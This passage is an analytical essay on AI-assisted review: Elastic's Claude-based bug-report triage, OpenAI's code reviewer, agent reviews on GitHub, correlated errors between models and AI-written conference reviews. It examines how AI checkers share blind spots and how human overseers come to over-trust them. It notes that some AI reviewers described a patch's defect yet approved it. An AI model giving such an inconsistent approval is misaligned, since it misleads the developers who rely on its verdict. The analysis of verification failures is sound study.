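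2. Claude assesses the report in eight stages. It asks who the realistic attacker is and whether that person already has equivalent access, and it applies rules about features that look like flaws but work as Elastic intended.
3. A second Claude process reads the original report and scores its severity before it sees the first analysis. If the two fundamentally disagree, a person takes over.
4. If the report seems worth testing, the system tries the described attack on an isolated machine that shuts down after 30 minutes.
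5. A security engineer reads the results and makes the decision.

Elastic tested the system on 764 old reports and found that it agreed with the human verdict 85% of the time. This is less impressive than it sounds because most reports are invalid. If Elastic's reports were like HackerOne's in general, a program that rejected every report would agree with the human verdict about 60–80% of the time.

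On a sample of 300 reports, five rounds of adjustment raised accuracy from 75% to 84% and precision from 52% to 68%. Elastic doesn't give the recall, which is the share of valid reports that the system accepted, but a rough estimate is possible. The system rejects about 70% of reports at the analysis stage. If it accepted 90 of the 300, about 61 of those would have been valid and 29 invalid. An accuracy of 84% means 48 errors in total, so it would also have rejected 19 valid reports, nearly a quarter of all the valid ones. If it accepted 120 reports instead, it would have missed only about a tenth. Because recall could vary this much at the same accuracy and precision, a programme should publish recall as well as accuracy.

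Elastic replies that its system's accuracy affects efficiency, not safety, because a person reviews every report before anyone acts on it. This is a real safeguard, but an engineer who decides within minutes from a prepared analysis may repeat its mistakes. Elastic itself found that reviewers, both human and AI, tend to adopt a report's framing, and that early versions of its system did so in over 30% of analyses. It also says that the 15% of cases where the system's decision differs from a person's go straight to people, but nobody can identify those cases until a person has decided them.

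Elastic adjusted its rules using its full history of more than 3,300 reports, so the 85% may be too favourable unless it kept the 764 reports separate. Elastic says the number that matters is performance on new reports, which it plans to publish.

### OpenAI's choice of precision over coverage

A bounty programme that misses a valid report may leave a dangerous flaw in place. OpenAI made the opposite error its main concern when it trained a model to review code. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that developers stop using a reviewer that raises too many false alarms, so they accepted somewhat lower recall in return for comments that developers would trust. A comment is worth making, on their account, when this sum is positive:

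P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human verification − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a correct comment saves $200, a developer needs 15 minutes ($25) to check it, and a false alarm costs another $10. The comment is worth making if its chance of being correct is above one in six. If checking takes an hour ($100), the chance must be above 52%. A comment about a spelling mistake that saves $5 isn't worth $25 of checking, even if it is certain to be correct. Trębacz and colleagues give a similar example.

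Checking a review comment can take an hour. In the talk *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz says that she several times thought a comment on her own code was wrong and only found out it was right after an hour of digging. She adds that even very experienced engineers found it hard to judge comments on code that wasn't theirs.

The model's ability matters as well as the threshold. When GPT-5 saw only the changed lines, it found many serious problems but also raised many false alarms. Giving it the whole repository and letting it run code improved precision and recall, and special training improved the results further. By October 2025, the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 outside pull requests a day.

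At OpenAI, authors changed their code after 52.7% of the AI reviewer's comments, with rates of 53% on human-written pull requests and 46% on those written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. This is a reasonable sign of precision, though authors may sometimes make a harmless change to settle a comment, or ignore a correct one. It doesn't measure how many bugs the reviewer missed. Trębacz and colleagues did measure recall, but only on problems that an earlier AI reviewer had raised and people had confirmed, so the test excluded any bugs the earlier reviewer missed.

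Putting precision first makes sense while people also read the code, because a bug that the AI misses is no more likely to get through than before. Once people treat a review without comments as proof that the code is safe, missed bugs matter much more, and a threshold chosen to avoid annoying developers may be too strict. Trębacz says that people at OpenAI have already begun to rely on the reviewer this way, although OpenAI has seen fewer merged changes that later needed a bug fix.

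### Review agents on public GitHub projects

Results are worse for the mix of tools that public projects use. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Ferdous et al., 2026) examines pull requests that coding agents opened on GitHub. Its dataset contains 19,450 review comments from 3,109 pull requests. The analysis focuses on the 2,456 pull requests that reviewers commented on without formally approving or rejecting them.

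| Who reviewed it | Pull requests | Merged | Closed without merging | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only AI or other automated reviewers | 281 | 45% | 35% | 20% |
| Only people | 1,176 | 68% | 22% | 10% |

Pull requests that both people and review agents had commented on fell in between, at 61% to 68% merged.

To see whether poor comments might explain the difference, Chowdhury and Ferdous examined the 98 pull requests in the first row that were closed without merging. They counted a comment as signal if it concerned a serious matter, such as a crash or a security hole, or an important one, such as architecture, speed or maintainability. They found these comments with keyword lists and checked them by hand. The signal ratio is the share of a pull request's comments that count as signal, so one comment about a crash and four about formatting give a ratio of 20%. The ratio was 30% or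 less in 60% of the 98 pull requests, and 12 of the 13 review agents averaged below 60%.

Chowdhury and Ferdous conclude that noisy comments contribute substantially to abandonment. Their data don't establish this, because they measured noise only in pull requests that failed, and the comments on merged ones may have been just as noisy. Maintainers also probably ignored some pull requests because they didn't want them, which would leave an automated reviewer as the only commenter and make a merge less likely. The keyword method can miss a useful comment that describes a logic error in ordinary words.

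Even so, the finding that many comments are trivial fits other evidence. Chowdhury and Ferdous cite a large study in which developers acted on 60% of human comments but only 0.9% to 19.2% of those from review agents, depending on the agent. OpenAI's 52.7% is far higher, which may be due to a better reviewer, more recent models or sympathetic colleagues.

### When reviewers share their errors

Adding a second reviewer helps less when it tends to miss the same flaws as the first. If two reviewers each miss 20% of flaws and their mistakes are unrelated, only 4% of flaws get past both. If the second misses 60% of the flaws that the first missed, 12% get past both, and if they miss exactly the same flaws, 20% do. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Won't Make Bug Bounty Hunters Obsolete. It Makes Them Indispensable* argues that a model checking its own work tends to agree with itself, and that when a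 whole industry relies on a few models, attackers can look for the flaws that all of them miss.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) measured how often models make the same mistake on multiple-choice questions. In a set of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. In a set of 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

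The comparison with random choice slightly exaggerates the problem, because some wrong answers are plausible enough to tempt careful people too. But the reason for a shared mistake hardly matters to someone who relies on agreement between models. Kim and colleagues show that a model grading another model accepts a wrong answer if it would have made the same mistake, so it overrates weaker models. It underrates stronger ones because it marks down correct answers it would not have given.

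Adding more models doesn't necessarily help. If fifteen models were each right 80% of the time and their mistakes were unrelated, the majority would be right more than 99% of the time. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested fifteen models on legal questions and found that the majority was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but it was often outvoted. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

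Reviewing differs from answering multiple-choice questions because a reviewer can look for flaws anywhere. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested reviewing more directly by planting 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by Claude in fresh sessions together found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%.

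Using a different model helped, but possibly only because that model was a better reviewer. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, and a cheaper model from Google was no better than Claude at reviewing Claude's work. The study has a single author, who had to exclude one batch of results because he couldn't confirm that they were unedited model output. Even the mixed pair missed 43% of the errors, so two reviews that found no errors would have been weak evidence that a piece was sound.

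Some errors escape because the reviewer lacks a fact, and another model won't supply it. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), Claude found all five ordinary programming bugs in every run. Another five bugs broke field-specific rules that the code didn't reveal. Four models from three families reviewed each of these bugs five times without a specification, and detection ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the bug and the model. In an earlier trial, Claude reviewed a rate-interpolation function five times. Each time it criticized how the data was sorted, missed that the interpolation method was wrong and declared the code correct, so the repeat reviews added nothing to the first.

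### AI-written reviews at a conference

Journals and conferences may rely on agreement between AI reviewers without knowing it. Pangram, the company whose detector *Organization Science* used, ran it on the public reviews of ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. DSHR's Blog's *Flooded Zones Part 1* (2026) quotes the company's account, which says that Pangram analysed about 19,000 papers and 70,000 reviews. It classed 15,899 reviews, or 21%, as fully AI-generated, and found some AI involvement in more than half.

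Few of the flagged reviews are likely to be false alarms if the detector is as accurate on reviews as it was in the independent test from 2025. But the estimate comes from a company that sells the detector, and it covers only the wording of the reviews. A reviewer may have read the paper closely and asked a model to write up the notes, or may not have opened the paper.

A typical ICLR paper had between three and four reviews. If AI-written reviews were spread at random, about one in five papers with four reviews would have had at least two written by AI. An editor would normally take an objection more seriously when two reviewers make it, but the agreement should count for less if both reviews came from similar models.

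DSHR's Blog recommends that journals use AI reviewers as a first filter, with each journal training the filter on its own papers. That would save editors time, but a filter trained on past papers could reject unusual work, and the journal won't find out if nobody reads the rejected papers.

### Making a second opinion worth more

The most common response to shared errors is to use different models. Cloudflare recommends finding vulnerabilities with one model and checking them with an entirely different one. Song's results suggest that this helps modestly. Kara Sprague, who runs HackerOne, doubts that using more models brings as much variety as using many human researchers, especially if the models are trained on similar data. HackerOne sells access to human researchers, so she has a commercial interest in this view.

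If a second model starts from the first one's conclusion, it may only repeat it. *Managing Verification Debt* (Celik and Al-Hashimi, 2026) points out that claims which keep informing one another in a closed circle don't corroborate each other independently. Elastic avoids this by having its second process form a view before it sees the first one's conclusion. Both processes run on Claude, yet in tests the second still found a problem in about 15% of cases, such as an inflated severity score.

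Reviewers have much less need to agree when each objection must come with evidence. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), Claude 5.5 models reviewed patches, including some that looked right but were wrong. Of 232 reviews that rejected a patch, 216 included either an input with its output or a command the reviewer had run with its result. A developer can repeat such a test without trusting the model. Elastic succeeds in about half of its attempts to reproduce reported attacks, and the results settle many cases that reviewers might otherwise argue about.

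But a reviewer that finds nothing has no such evidence to offer. Requiring proof therefore improves precision but does little for recall, which is what shared errors mostly affect. Some reviewers in the same study described a patch's defect and then approved the patch, perhaps because they treated the behaviour in question as not required by the task.

The remaining safeguard is people checking the AI's work, but this can be less independent than it seems. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Several were impressed that the AI had read the code behind a paper, and one said a human reviewer wouldn't have opened it. Another thought one of the AI's objections was right but hadn't gone through all the code to make sure. A third confirmed a claim with Claude Code, itself an AI system.

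People can also check a random sample of what the AI rejected, but the sample must be very large when valid reports are rare. The 90% filter in the example rejected 860 reports, of which 5 were valid. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the five, people would have to read about 390 of the rejected reports, which would take nearly three times as long as reading the 140 that passed.

Running the filter on old reports that people have already confirmed takes much less work. If it passes all 60 of 60 valid reports that its developers didn't use to adjust it, the rule of three implies that it probably misses fewer than 5% of reports like them. The old reports have to cover each kind of flaw, though. When Elastic went from its sample of 300 to its full history, it found that the system was rejecting valid reports of cross-site scripting, a common attack on websites.
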